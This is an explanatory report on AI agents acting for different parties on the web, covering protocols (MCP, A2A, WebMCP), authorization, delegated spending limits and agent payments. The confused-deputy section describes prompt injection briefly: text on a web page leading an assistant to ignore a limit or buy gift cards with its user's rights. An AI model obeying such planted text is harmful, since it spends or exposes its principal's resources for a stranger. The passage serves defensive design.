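# The agentic web: AI agents that act for different parties across services, personal data and public information

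## What the agentic web is and how a request travels through it

The agentic web is a network in which AI agents act for people, companies and public bodies, use one another's services and make commitments that bind those they act for. An agent is software that runs on a language model and works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has (such as a browser, a mail account or a payment service), and observes the result. It repeats these steps until it has finished the task. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. It can also pause the loop to ask a human for approval. A chatbot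 that answers a question and stops is not an agent, because it has no loop. In this field, words such as "plans" are shorthand for output that people would call planning if a human had produced it, and using them does not imply that the model understands.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterparty is the person, organisation or other agent on the other side of an interaction. On the agentic web, the two agents in an exchange have different principals, who may want different things and cannot inspect or correct each other's software. This differs from the more familiar case of one company's team of agents. A coding assistant, for example, may split a job among several worker agents, but they all serve one owner, who sets their goals, controls their permissions and can stop any of them.

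*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for an internet in which autonomous agents "persistently plan, coordinate, and execute goal-directed tasks" alongside human users. This definition would also include a single firm's agents working across many sites. The paper describes a request as travelling in a cycle. A user submits a task, the system plans it and finds suitable agents and tools, those agents consult each other and do the work, and the result returns to the user.

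### One errand, step by step

Ana, a fictional patient, has to see a specialist at a public hospital in another city. Three agents, each acting for a different principal, take part in arranging the trip: Ana's assistant, the hospital's booking agent and a travel platform's agent.

1. Ana asks her assistant to arrange the visit and allows it to spend up to €400. The assistant reads her mail, where it finds the referral letter, and her calendar, to see when she is free.
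2. The hospital's agent offers Thursday 15 April at nine in the morning. The assistant accepts. At that hour Ana will need a hotel the night before.
3. Before the assistant books any travel, the hospital changes the date. Its agent sends a sentence of ordinary prose: "We are moving your appointment forward by one day."
4. The hospital means Wednesday 14 April. The assistant takes "forward" to mean later and writes Friday 16 April into the calendar.
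5. The assistant asks the travel platform's agent for a return train and a room on Thursday night. The platform sells it a €60 ticket, good for any day that week, and a non-refundable room for €180. The total of €240 is well under the cap, so the assistant has no reason to check with Ana.
6. The assistant tells Ana that everything is in order.

On Monday a hospital reminder gives Ana the right date, in time for her to keep the appointment. She needs a room on Tuesday night but has paid for one on Thursday. A second room at the same price would bring her spending to €420, which is over the cap.

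The error in this story arose at a handoff, the point at which one agent passes a task, a message or data to another. Nobody lied, and the travel platform received a complete and valid order. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company employee asks a chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent as plain text. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose a structured handoff, a form with named fields that halts the booking if any field is empty. Such errors are common enough to justify the extra work. Cemri and colleagues, whom they cite, traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between the agents.

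A date field containing "14 April" would have saved Ana €180. The company in the Sydney case can impose its form on both agents because it owns them, but Ana and the hospital have no such control over each other's software.

### An idea from 2001

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) opens with an early version of this errand. Lucy is at the doctor's office, and her mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and matches their free appointments against Lucy's and her brother Pete's calendars. Pete dislikes the first plan because of the traffic, so he has his own agent search again. Lucy's agent gives Pete's agent the data already sorted and the certificates needed for access.

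The agents in this story needed little intelligence, because the web pages were to carry the meaning. The owner of a clinic's site would annotate it with three-part statements, much like the subject, verb and object of a sentence: this doctor, works at, this clinic. Shared vocabularies, called ontologies, would define each term. Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his co-authors illustrated the need for them with a firm that hires clowns to bring balloons to its customers. The clown service copies the firm's list of billing addresses, some of which are post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. The mistake happens because "address" has two meanings, as does Ana's "forward".

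Common languages for agents were older still. Petrova, Bliznioukov and colleagues (2025), in *From Semantic Web and MAS to Agentic AI*, trace them to the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the mid-1990s and to the message standards that the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published by 1998. Toolkits followed, and in 2001 a project called Agentcities linked agent platforms into a worldwide testbed. Little of this was used outside research. Petrova and colleagues blame the expense of annotating pages by hand and the difficulty of getting many people to agree on an ontology. They argue that the main bottleneck was the agents, which could not reason well enough to make the effort worthwhile.

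Language models changed both sides of that calculation. A model can read a page written for people, so the clinic's office manager no longer has to annotate it, and newer protocols such as MCP and A2A can leave much more of the interpretation to the agents. But this brings back ambiguity, because a language model will interpret the hospital's sentence, rightly or wrongly, where software of the 2001 kind could not have used it at all. Structure is also still useful. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a paper for the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, Le Hegaret (2026) notes that ordinary pages still cause extraction errors and that agents currently favour lightly formatted text and structured data.

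### How much common rule binds two agents

Reid and colleagues sort interactions into three tiers, according to the minimum of common governance that binds any two agents in them.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules. It can trust the agents because it knows where each came from. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace operator. Each still governs its own agents, and trust between the organisations depends on the framework. Open environments have no central authority. Participants distrust each other by default and have to contain and verify every interaction, and the only shared rules are the standards they adopt voluntarily. Who can fix a problem differs across the three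 tiers. The risks accumulate, so an open environment has all the risks of the other two as well as its own.

An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable they are. It can also enter one by accident. Suppose a company builds a customer-service system under singular governance, assuming its customers are human. The first customer to use an agent adds a component that the company does not govern, which makes the failures of federated or open systems possible.

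Ana's errand spans two tiers. Her assistant deals with the travel platform under federated governance if the platform's terms cover customers' agents and Ana has accepted them. It deals with the hospital in the open tier, unless a health authority has set rules for patients' agents. The mistake began in the exchange with the hospital, where no rules applied, and then reached the travel platform as an order that broke none of the platform's rules. A dinner that Ana's assistant arranges with her brother's assistant would fall outside the scheme, because Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

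### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures between agents by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. When agents fail to cooperate, it is miscoordination if they have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when competing sellers keep prices up.

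To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose its move. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate doesn't estimate how often agents miscoordinate in practice. But each copy was competent by its own convention, so the result isolates the conflict between conventions as the cause. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which agents that run the equipment in a pathogen laboratory miscoordinate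 over how to uphold biosafety standards.

In this scheme, conflict means any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and an assistant reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Because that assistant is serving its user faithfully, better alignment between each agent and its own user does not remove the problem.

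The evidence for collusion comes from simpler software than AI agents. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets with two competing sellers, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%. This can happen without developers intending it, because an algorithm can learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable. Attacks and incompetence can also cause a group of agents to fail, but they treat these separately, among the risk factors that contribute to all three failures.

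Ana's booking for the wrong night began as miscoordination, because she and the hospital both wanted her to arrive on the right day. If the hotel has an empty room on Tuesday that it would not otherwise sell, exchanging the nights would help Ana and cost the hotel almost nothing. If the agents stick to "non-refundable" and miss that exchange, the result is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, even if the agents remain polite.

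### How much of this exists

Traffic from agents is growing very fast, but nobody knows exactly how fast. Le Hegaret quotes Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, as finding that daily requests from agents rose by more than 1,700% in the twelve months to September 2026. He warns that vendors' figures are not directly comparable, because each vendor measures a different slice of traffic on its own network; they also underrepresent Asia and the Pacific. Other published figures vary widely. Fortune (2026) reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to the security firm HUMAN Security. DataDome, another security firm, counts all AI traffic together and finds growth of 82%, to 1.7% of requests in June 2026. Ruishu, a Chinese provider, puts traffic from agents alone at 8 to 12%.

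Total bot traffic is a poor measure of agent traffic. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), but for much of it no user is waiting for a response. In June, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were made to collect training data for AI models.

HUMAN Security also breaks down agent traffic by product and by type of page. Le Hegaret quotes the shares for June, and HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) gives those for August.

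| Share of agent traffic | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity's browser) | 47.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 20.8% | 22% |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 7.0% | 19.8% |
| Atlas (OpenAI's browser) | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not listed | 7.3% |
| Product and search pages | 79% | 80% |
| Checkout and payment pages | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The ranking depends heavily on product decisions. OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app, which may explain much of the jump in ChatGPT Agent's share.

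Agents reach a checkout page in 2.3% of their visits, and those visits need not end in a purchase. The low share suggests that people use agents mostly to look things up, but an agent that opens forty hotel listings and pays for one would produce about the same ratio. Sites also block many agents. HUMAN Security, which sells software for controlling this traffic, recorded a blocking rate of 21.9% in August, the highest so far.

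All these figures describe agents that visit websites, most of which were built for people. Agents deal with other agents much less often. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found multi-agent coordination by design to be "rare" even within organisations. Companies had several agents but had not deliberately connected them across business functions. The agents that faced outward had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook, and often only one was active at a time. These findings are a snapshot of selected firms in a market that changes by the month. Consumers like Ana are further along than organisations like the hospital, because they can install a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw without asking a compliance department. These agents have started to appear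 as "users" of services that companies designed for human customers.

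## Connecting agents to services and to one another

Ana's assistant can reach the hospital by clicking through its booking page as Ana would, calling an interface the hospital has built for software, or sending a request to the hospital's own agent. The assistant has to guess less when the hospital has built more in advance.

### Operating the page

An agent that operates a web page works from a screenshot or from the page's code. It finds the control that looks right, clicks or types, and then looks at the page again. The hospital doesn't have to build anything, so this works on almost any site that allows the agent access. Ana can watch, and she can take over when the page requires something she would rather type herself.

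This approach is weak because the assistant has to infer from outside information that the site's software already contains. *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* (Salkever, 2026) lists typical failures: a button moves, a label changes, or the agent has to reconstruct the site's internal rules. For instance, a booking page might show no Wednesdays until the patient has picked a department, and an agent that misses this will conclude that the hospital is full on Wednesdays. The agent's developer has to work around such problems, and may have to do so again after each redesign. Salkever gives no failure rates, so it's hard to tell how much more reliable a purpose-built interface would be.

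### Calling a structured interface

A structured interface is a list of operations that a program can request by name, each with defined inputs. Many services have offered one for years, but each in its own format, so developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides a common format. A hospital, for example, can run an MCP server that publishes its operations as "tools". Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of its inputs and their types. The assistant's language model reads the list of tools, picks one and fills in the inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns the result.

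Suppose the hospital offers a tool called find_appointments, which needs a department and an earliest date. If the assistant leaves out the date, the server can answer "input_required" and attach a form. The assistant then repeats its original call with the answer added. Since a revision in July 2026, the server no longer has to keep a session open for this, because every request carries the details needed to process it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the revision, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. That figure shows heavy use by programmers, but it does not measure how many services an assistant like Ana's can reach.

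Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets the rules for these forms. A form is a flat list of text, number, yes/no and multiple-choice fields. The server can mark a field as required and can restrict a text field to dates. The user may accept, decline or cancel, and must be able to correct the answers before they are sent. A server must not use a form to ask for passwords or payment details. It must send the user to a web page for those, so that they never pass through the assistant.

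The hospital does most of the work, since it has to write the server and update it as its booking system and the protocol change. The July revision broke compatibility in places, although the features it marks for removal will keep working for at least twelve months. The assistant also can't change an appointment over MCP unless the hospital has written a tool for that, even if the website has a button for it.

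### Tools inside the page

A newer proposal, WebMCP, moves the tools into the web page. The draft specification, *WebMCP* (Web Machine Learning Community Group), compares a page that uses WebMCP to an MCP server whose tools run in the browser. The tools can therefore use Ana's existing login and the site's own checks. A site that already has a booking form may need little extra work. *Declarative API* (Klepper, 2026) explains that the owner adds a tool name and description to the form's code, and the browser turns the form's fields into the tool's inputs.

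Owners can also attach safety labels to a tool. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes one that marks actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight or transferring money, so that the browser can require the user's confirmation first. If the travel platform had put this label on its non-refundable room, Ana might have seen "Thursday night" before she paid for it. But the label is off by default. The site's owner decides whether to set it, and a seller that dislikes interrupting a sale has little reason to.

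WebMCP is usable but unfinished. It is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track, and its editors were still removing and moving functions this year (Nabors, 2026, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*). It works in ChatGPT's built-in browser and in Chrome for sites that sign up to a trial. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) describes a similar trial in Edge. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are already putting it into live products. A hospital that adopts WebMCP now should expect to redo some of the work.

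### Why the W3C expects browsers to stay central

Le Hegaret now thinks it unlikely that MCP will ever reach the scale of the web. A year ago, he writes, the common expectation was that agents would bypass the browser and connect directly to MCP servers and other programming interfaces. Service providers still rely on websites because the browser already solves problems that any replacement would have to solve again. It isolates sites from one another, logs users in, confirms which site they are dealing with and keeps their identities on different sites separate. Most importantly, in his view, it gives a person a place to intervene. All the major AI platforms now provide a browser or a way to operate one.

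The W3C writes standards for browsers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still strong on coverage, because a small clinic already has a website and little reason to run an MCP server as well. It is weaker as a forecast of where agents will do most of their business, because a handful of travel platforms can account for a large share of bookings, and each can easily afford an MCP server. Ana's assistant could buy the train ticket over MCP and use the browser for the hospital. MCP's own rule also sends users back to a web page for passwords and payment details, and WebMCP makes the distinction between using MCP and using the browser even less clear.

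A public hospital has another reason to start from its website, because it must keep the booking page for patients who have no AI assistant, and any other interface is an extra expense. Labelling the existing form is probably the cheapest option, provided that the WebMCP draft stabilises.

### What agents cost the sites they read

Under the old arrangement, sites let search engines copy their pages and received visitors in return. Le Hegaret notes that AI systems offer no systematic equivalent, and that some heavily crawled categories of site lost up to 40% of their human traffic in under a year. This is a problem for Wikipedia, whose donors and volunteer editors come from its readers. He quotes Bernadette Meehan, chief executive of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as saying in September 2026 that scraping, the automated copying of pages, "takes a toll on our infrastructure".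 Much of that copying is for training models rather than errands like Ana's, but the site pays to answer both kinds of request, and the rules that sites publish for crawlers do not reliably control either.

Publishers can make each visit cheaper by offering agents plain text. According to Salkever, the payments company Adyen found that AI bots made 11.6% of more than ten million requests to its documentation site. Most of the generative-AI traffic came from coding assistants. Adyen responded by adding lightly formatted versions of its pages, an index file for AI systems and a complete copy to download. It has a commercial reason to do this that a free encyclopedia lacks, since a programmer whose assistant reads the instructions correctly may become a paying customer.

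A downloadable copy also suits only material that changes slowly. A hospital's available appointments change by the hour, so agents will keep checking them. If thousands of patients ask their assistants to watch for a cancellation, and each assistant checks every minute, the booking page will get far more requests than the patients would make themselves. Notifying the assistants when a place opens, which the third route allows, would put much less load on the hospital's system.

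### One exchange with the hospital's agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing a task to someone else's agent. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The assistant sees only a description of the hospital's agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, not the agent's tools, memory or plans. The hospital can therefore keep its internal systems private, but it has to run its own agent, which is more work than labelling a form.

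This description is called an agent card. It is a public file in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. The table shows the card's main fields from A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, with entries that Ana's hospital might use.

| Field | The hospital's entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| name | Outpatient Booking Agent | yes |
| description | Books, changes and cancels specialist appointments | yes |
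| provider | The hospital's name and website | no |
| version | 2.1.0 | yes |
| supportedInterfaces | One address, its message format and the A2A version (1.0) | yes |
| capabilities | Can stream progress and send notifications | yes |
| securitySchemes | Patient login | no |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Plain text and JSON | yes |
| skills | "change-appointment", with a description, keywords and a sample request | yes |
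| signatures | None | no |

If all goes well, the exchange runs like this:

1. **Discovery.** The referral letter gives the hospital's web domain. The assistant looks there for a file called agent-card.json, which A2A agents publish at a fixed path. This works only because the assistant already knows which hospital it wants. To find an unfamiliar one it would need a registry, a catalogue of agents that somebody maintains.
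2. **Request.** The assistant picks the first interface on the card that it can use and sends a message asking for an appointment in April. A message consists of parts, each of which holds text, a file, a link or structured data. The assistant also states which version of A2A it is using, because the hospital's agent would take a missing version to mean the older 0.3.
3. **Progress.** The hospital's agent opens a task, gives it a number and reports its state, first "submitted" and then "working". The assistant can check back from time to time, keep a connection open, or leave an address for notifications.
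4. **Question.** The task moves to "input required", with a message that offers Thursday 15 April at nine. The assistant accepts, quoting the task number.
5. **Result.** The task moves to "completed". The confirmation arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task, and contains the date as structured data.

The hospital then changes the date. Telling Ana's assistant is difficult under A2A, because a completed task accepts no further messages and the hospital's agent need not keep the notification address once the task is over. The hospital could hold the task open until the day of the visit. Or its agent could start a new exchange with Ana's assistant, but then the assistant needs its own address where other agents can reach it, which an app on a phone may not have. Otherwise, the change will probably arrive by email.

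Suppose the hospital has kept the task open and sends its sentence about moving the appointment "forward" as a progress message. If the update carries a timestamp, the protocol requires a standard format that can give the sending time to the millisecond, but it has no such rule for the date of the appointment. The specification also warns against relying on messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some. Results should go into artifacts instead, but an artifact containing only the same sentence would still be valid under the protocol.

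An MCP tool has a schema for its inputs, but a skill on an A2A card does not. The card can list JSON as an accepted format, but not the fields to send. Two hospitals could both advertise "change-appointment" and expect different data. They could fix this with an extension, a published add-on to A2A that defines the fields of an appointment. If the hospital's card lists the extension as required, an assistant that doesn't support it gets an error instead of an ambiguous sentence. Ana's general-purpose assistant then couldn't use the hospital's agent until its developer added support. The hospitals would also have to agree on the fields, and the difficulty of reaching that kind of agreement was one of the things that held back the Semantic Web.

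### A form with an empty date

The structured handoff that Reid and colleagues propose for companies can help Ana even if the hospital never adopts it. Her assistant keeps its own form for the visit, and its harness blocks travel bookings until every required field is filled. The harness accepts a date or time only if the hospital has written it out in full.

| Field | After the hospital's sentence | After one question |
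|---|---|---|
| Previous date | 2027-04-15 | 2027-04-15 |
| New date (required) | empty | 2027-04-14 |
| New time (required) | empty | 09:00 |

The assistant booked the wrong night when it had only free text. With the form, the sentence leaves two fields empty, the second because the hospital didn't mention the time. The harness stops, and the assistant asks the hospital's agent for the new date and time, then books the room for Tuesday night. Ana spends €240, as before, and doesn't need a second room.

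The form has to be used at the handoff where the meaning could get lost. A form on the travel platform would not have helped, because the assistant would have confidently entered Thursday night and the platform would have accepted it as a valid date.

It also matters who fills in the field. If the language model is allowed to infer the date from the sentence, it will enter 2027-04-16, which passes every format check. Default values carry a similar risk. The Model Context Protocol lets a server supply them and recommends that the assistant's software pre-fill them, so if a hospital used the old date as the default, the field would contain the wrong date instead of being empty.

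Even an agent that pauses to ask for missing details may still not get all of them. In the A2A specification's example, a client asks an agent to book a flight. The agent pauses the task and asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. The client names San Francisco and New York, and the example ends without a travel date.

A read-back catches more of these errors. Before the assistant pays for anything, it sends the hospital the date it is about to act on, and the hospital's booking system compares that date with its own record. Friday 16 April would fail the comparison no matter how the assistant arrived at it. A read-back requires one extra message and some cooperation from the hospital, so it makes most sense for the few details that trigger a payment or an action that is hard to undo.

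### Described skills and delivered messages

An agent card is the provider's own description of what its agent can do. The specification defines skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but the protocol does not test this. Ghumare compares the sample requests on a card to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. A travel platform that competes for bookings might gain a good deal by exaggerating, while a public hospital gains little. If the card is signed, the assistant can check that it comes from the named provider and has not been altered, but the signature does not show whether the provider's claims are accurate.

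When the hospital's agent sends a notification, the software that receives it for Ana's assistant returns a standard success code, which confirms only that the message arrived. It would return the same code whether the assistant then wrote Wednesday or Friday in the calendar. The "completed" status is also the hospital agent's own report on its work. A2A does not give the assistant a view of the booking system, so to check the appointment independently, the assistant would have to look elsewhere, such as the hospital's page for patients.

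## Proving whom an agent works for and limiting what it may do

Ana's assistant could check the appointment independently on the hospital's page for patients, but the hospital should show that page only to Ana or to someone who acts for her. The hospital needs to know four things before it answers the assistant.

| What the hospital needs to know | In Ana's errand | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
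| Which software is calling | Her assistant, a commercial product | The product's name, under its operator's signature |
| Who operates it | The company that runs the assistant | A signed web request and an entry in a registry |
| Which principal it acts for | Ana | An access token or a verifiable credential |
| What that principal allowed | Changing this one appointment | The limits in the token; for purchases, a mandate |

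Services often get only one of these answers and guess the rest. If the assistant types Ana's password into the login page, the hospital learns whose account it is and assumes Ana is at the keyboard. It can't tell that software is involved, so it can't give the software fewer rights than Ana has.

### Signed requests

Programs that visit websites have long identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but anyone can copy that line. Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing, adds a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

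1. The company behind Ana's assistant publishes its public key at a fixed path on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the company's software signs the name of the site it is contacting, the time and an expiry time. It adds a pointer to the company's domain.
3. The hospital's server fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The hospital applies its own policy. It might let this company's agents through and slow down unsigned ones.

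OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has signed its requests in this way since 2025. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key recently signed this request for this site. It does not identify Ana, and OpenAI could replace the model behind the key without the hospital noticing. The method also suits agents on the operator's servers better than agents on a user's own computer, because anyone with the program could extract a shared key from it. The maker of a local agent would have to give each installation its own key or sign every request centrally.

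A signature identifies only a domain name, which could belong to anyone. Registries address this by listing agents with their keys, the company responsible and a contact address. Cloudflare, for example, keeps a list of bots it has verified. Such a list is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and its operator decides which agents to include.

### Access to Ana's account

OAuth, a standard from 2012, lets Ana give the assistant part of her access without giving it her password. The assistant sends her to the hospital's own login page, where she logs in and sees what the assistant is asking for. If she approves, the hospital issues an access token, a string that the assistant attaches to its later requests. The token might allow the assistant to read and change appointments for one hour, but the hospital would reject a request to open her test results.

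These permissions, called scopes, are usually coarse. A scope for changing appointments would let the assistant cancel all of Ana's appointments, including ones unrelated to this trip. An extension from 2023, Rich Authorization Requests, allows structured limits such as one department and one range of dates. Another extension, Token Exchange, has separate fields for the person whose rights the token conveys and for the software using them. Filling in both fields lets the hospital's records show that the assistant changed the appointment on Ana's behalf, rather than attributing the change to Ana alone.

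OAuth works when Ana already has an account with the service. If she doesn't, a verifiable credential can help, which is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. For example, Ana's insurer could state that she has cover, and a clinic that has never dealt with her could check the signature without contacting the insurer. Some formats let her show that she has cover without revealing her date of birth. Ana could also sign a credential that names the assistant as her representative. The clinic still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer, and a valid credential can contain a false statement.

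### A €400 budget passed down a chain

Ana has allowed her assistant to spend up to €400. If that limit is written only in the assistant's instructions, the language model may misread it, or text on a web page may lead the model to ignore it, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limit. The payment provider is the best place to do this because it processes every charge.

The assistant passes part of the budget to the travel platform's agent, which passes part of its own share to the hotel.

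| Grant | Purpose | Limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | Travel and a room for the hospital visit | €400 | Two weeks |
| Assistant to the travel platform's agent | One return train ticket and one night's room | €250 | One day |
| Travel platform's agent to the hotel | One night's room | €180 | Fifteen minutes |

Each grant has to be at least as narrow as the one above it in amount, purpose and duration. If the platform's agent wrote €300 into the hotel's grant, the payment provider would follow the chain upwards, find the €250 limit and refuse the charge.

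Checking each grant against its parent isn't enough, though. The platform's agent could give two hotels grants of €180 each. Both are below its €250 limit, but together they come to €360. The rule must therefore be that what a holder has spent plus what it has passed on can't exceed its own grant. In the errand, the €60 ticket and the €180 room come to €240, which is within the platform's agent's €250.

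Enforcing a limit on the combined total of several grants is harder than enforcing each grant's own limit. Anyone who holds two grants can compare them, but adding up all the grants requires someone who knows about all of them. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers proposed in 2014, let any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. But a service that checks one copy of such a token can't tell what has already been bought with other copies, so someone still has to keep a running total.

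If the payment provider had enforced the cap, it would have refused Ana's second room until she raised the limit. The first booking would still have gone through, because a cap doesn't prevent mistakes that cost less than the limit. The grant could also specify the night, so that the hotel would reject a booking for any other night. That helps only if the date comes from the hospital's record and not from the assistant's calendar.

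Who can read the chain also matters. A hotel that sees all of it learns that Ana has a hospital appointment and had €400 to spend, and could use this to set its price. If the payment provider checks the chain instead, the hotel needs only a yes or no.

### Expiry and revocation

If Ana changes her mind halfway through, how soon cancelling her permission takes effect depends on how services check tokens. Many tokens carry the issuer's signature, so a service can check them without asking the issuer. This is fast, but a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If the service asks the issuer each time instead, cancellation is immediate, but each check requires an extra request and the issuer learns where and when Ana uses each token.

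A common compromise is a token that the assistant has to renew every few minutes. When Ana withdraws her permission, the renewals stop. The grants further down the chain have to lapse too, or the hotel could still charge €180 under the permission she withdrew. With the durations in the table, it could do so for at most fifteen minutes. Revocation can't undo a completed purchase, so if the assistant has already bought the non-refundable room, Ana needs the hotel's cooperation or a remedy against somebody.

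### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared computer. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system folder because it stored usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and used the authority of one to carry out a request from the other.

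The hospital's booking agent could make the same mistake, because it needs access to every patient's appointments. Suppose another patient's assistant asks it to free the nine o'clock slot on Wednesday, which is Ana's. If the agent connects to the booking system with its own rights, the system will accept the change, because the agent may change any appointment. This can happen even if the other assistant's login is genuine, because nobody checks the other patient's rights when the change is made.

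The remedy is for the agent to use the caller's rights instead of its own. It presents a token for the patient who made the request, and the booking system blocks access to anyone else's slot. The agent should not just forward whatever token it receives, because a token meant for one service could then give access to another. The Model Context Protocol requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass them on.

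Ana's assistant is also a deputy. It can read her mail and spend her money, and it reads pages written by strangers. In Hardy's case, the instruction arrived separately from the data. Ana's assistant is a language model, which receives her instructions and a stranger's text in the same stream, so it may use her rights for the stranger. Narrow tokens reduce what the stranger can gain, though they don't prevent such misuse. For example, an assistant with a grant for only one room and one train ticket can't buy gift cards, even if a page it reads contains instructions to do so.

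### Signed mandates and limited payment tokens

Card payment systems are normally designed on the assumption that cardholders make purchases themselves. If Ana gives the assistant her card number, the hotel and her bank see an ordinary purchase, but not her limit. If she later tells the bank that she never approved the room, the bank has no record of what she did approve.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates that record through mandates, signed statements of what a principal has allowed. Under the version that Google published in September 2025, the purchase of Ana's room would go as follows:

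1. Ana won't be at her phone later, so she signs an intent mandate in advance. It allows one night near the hospital for at most €180 and expires on Monday.
2. The hotel sends the assistant a cart that lists the room, the night, the price and the cancellation terms. The hotel signs it, so it can't later claim to have offered something else.
3. If Ana turns out to be available, she reviews the cart and signs it herself, which produces a cart mandate. Otherwise the assistant may accept a cart that fits her intent mandate.
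4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and Ana's bank. It shows that an agent took part and whether Ana was present, so the bank can judge the risk.
5. The bank approves the charge and the hotel confirms the booking.

A cart mandate is strong evidence in a dispute because Ana's signature would cover the words "Thursday 15 April, non-refundable", and she would have had a chance to notice the date. An intent mandate is weaker evidence. If it allows a room for "the night before my appointment", she and the hotel can still argue about which night that was. Neither mandate shows that the assistant understood the hospital's message, and liability law determines who pays for an authorised mistake.

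The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in the same month, relies more on a limited payment token. The shopper chooses something in ChatGPT, the merchant's system returns the full price with tax and delivery, and the shopper confirms. The payment provider then issues a token that works only for that merchant and checkout session, up to a maximum amount and for a short time. The merchant charges the token through its own payment processor. A hotel's attempt to charge €200 on a €180 token would fail, and a thief could do little with the token elsewhere. But the shopper signs nothing, so proof that Ana confirmed the purchase would come mainly from the records of the company that runs the assistant, which may itself be a party to the dispute.

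The card networks start by identifying the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests built on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth, so that merchants can distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. Both schemes can provide evidence for the procedures that banks and merchants already use to handle disputed card payments.

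| Scheme | Main evidence in a dispute | What remains open | Development so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The principal's signature on an instruction or a cart, and the merchant's signature on the offer | Whether a cart fits a loosely worded instruction | Published September 2025; Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, a login-standards body, in April 2026 |
| ACP | A token limited to one merchant, checkout and amount | Whether the shopper understood and confirmed the order | Launched with checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025; OpenAI turned back towards merchants' own checkouts in March 2026 |
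| Mastercard Agent Pay | A card token tied to a registered agent, and the cardholder's enrolment | What the cardholder told the agent to buy | Announced April 2025; live for US cardholders since late 2025 |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed request from an approved agent | Whether the purchase matched the user's wishes | Published October 2025 |

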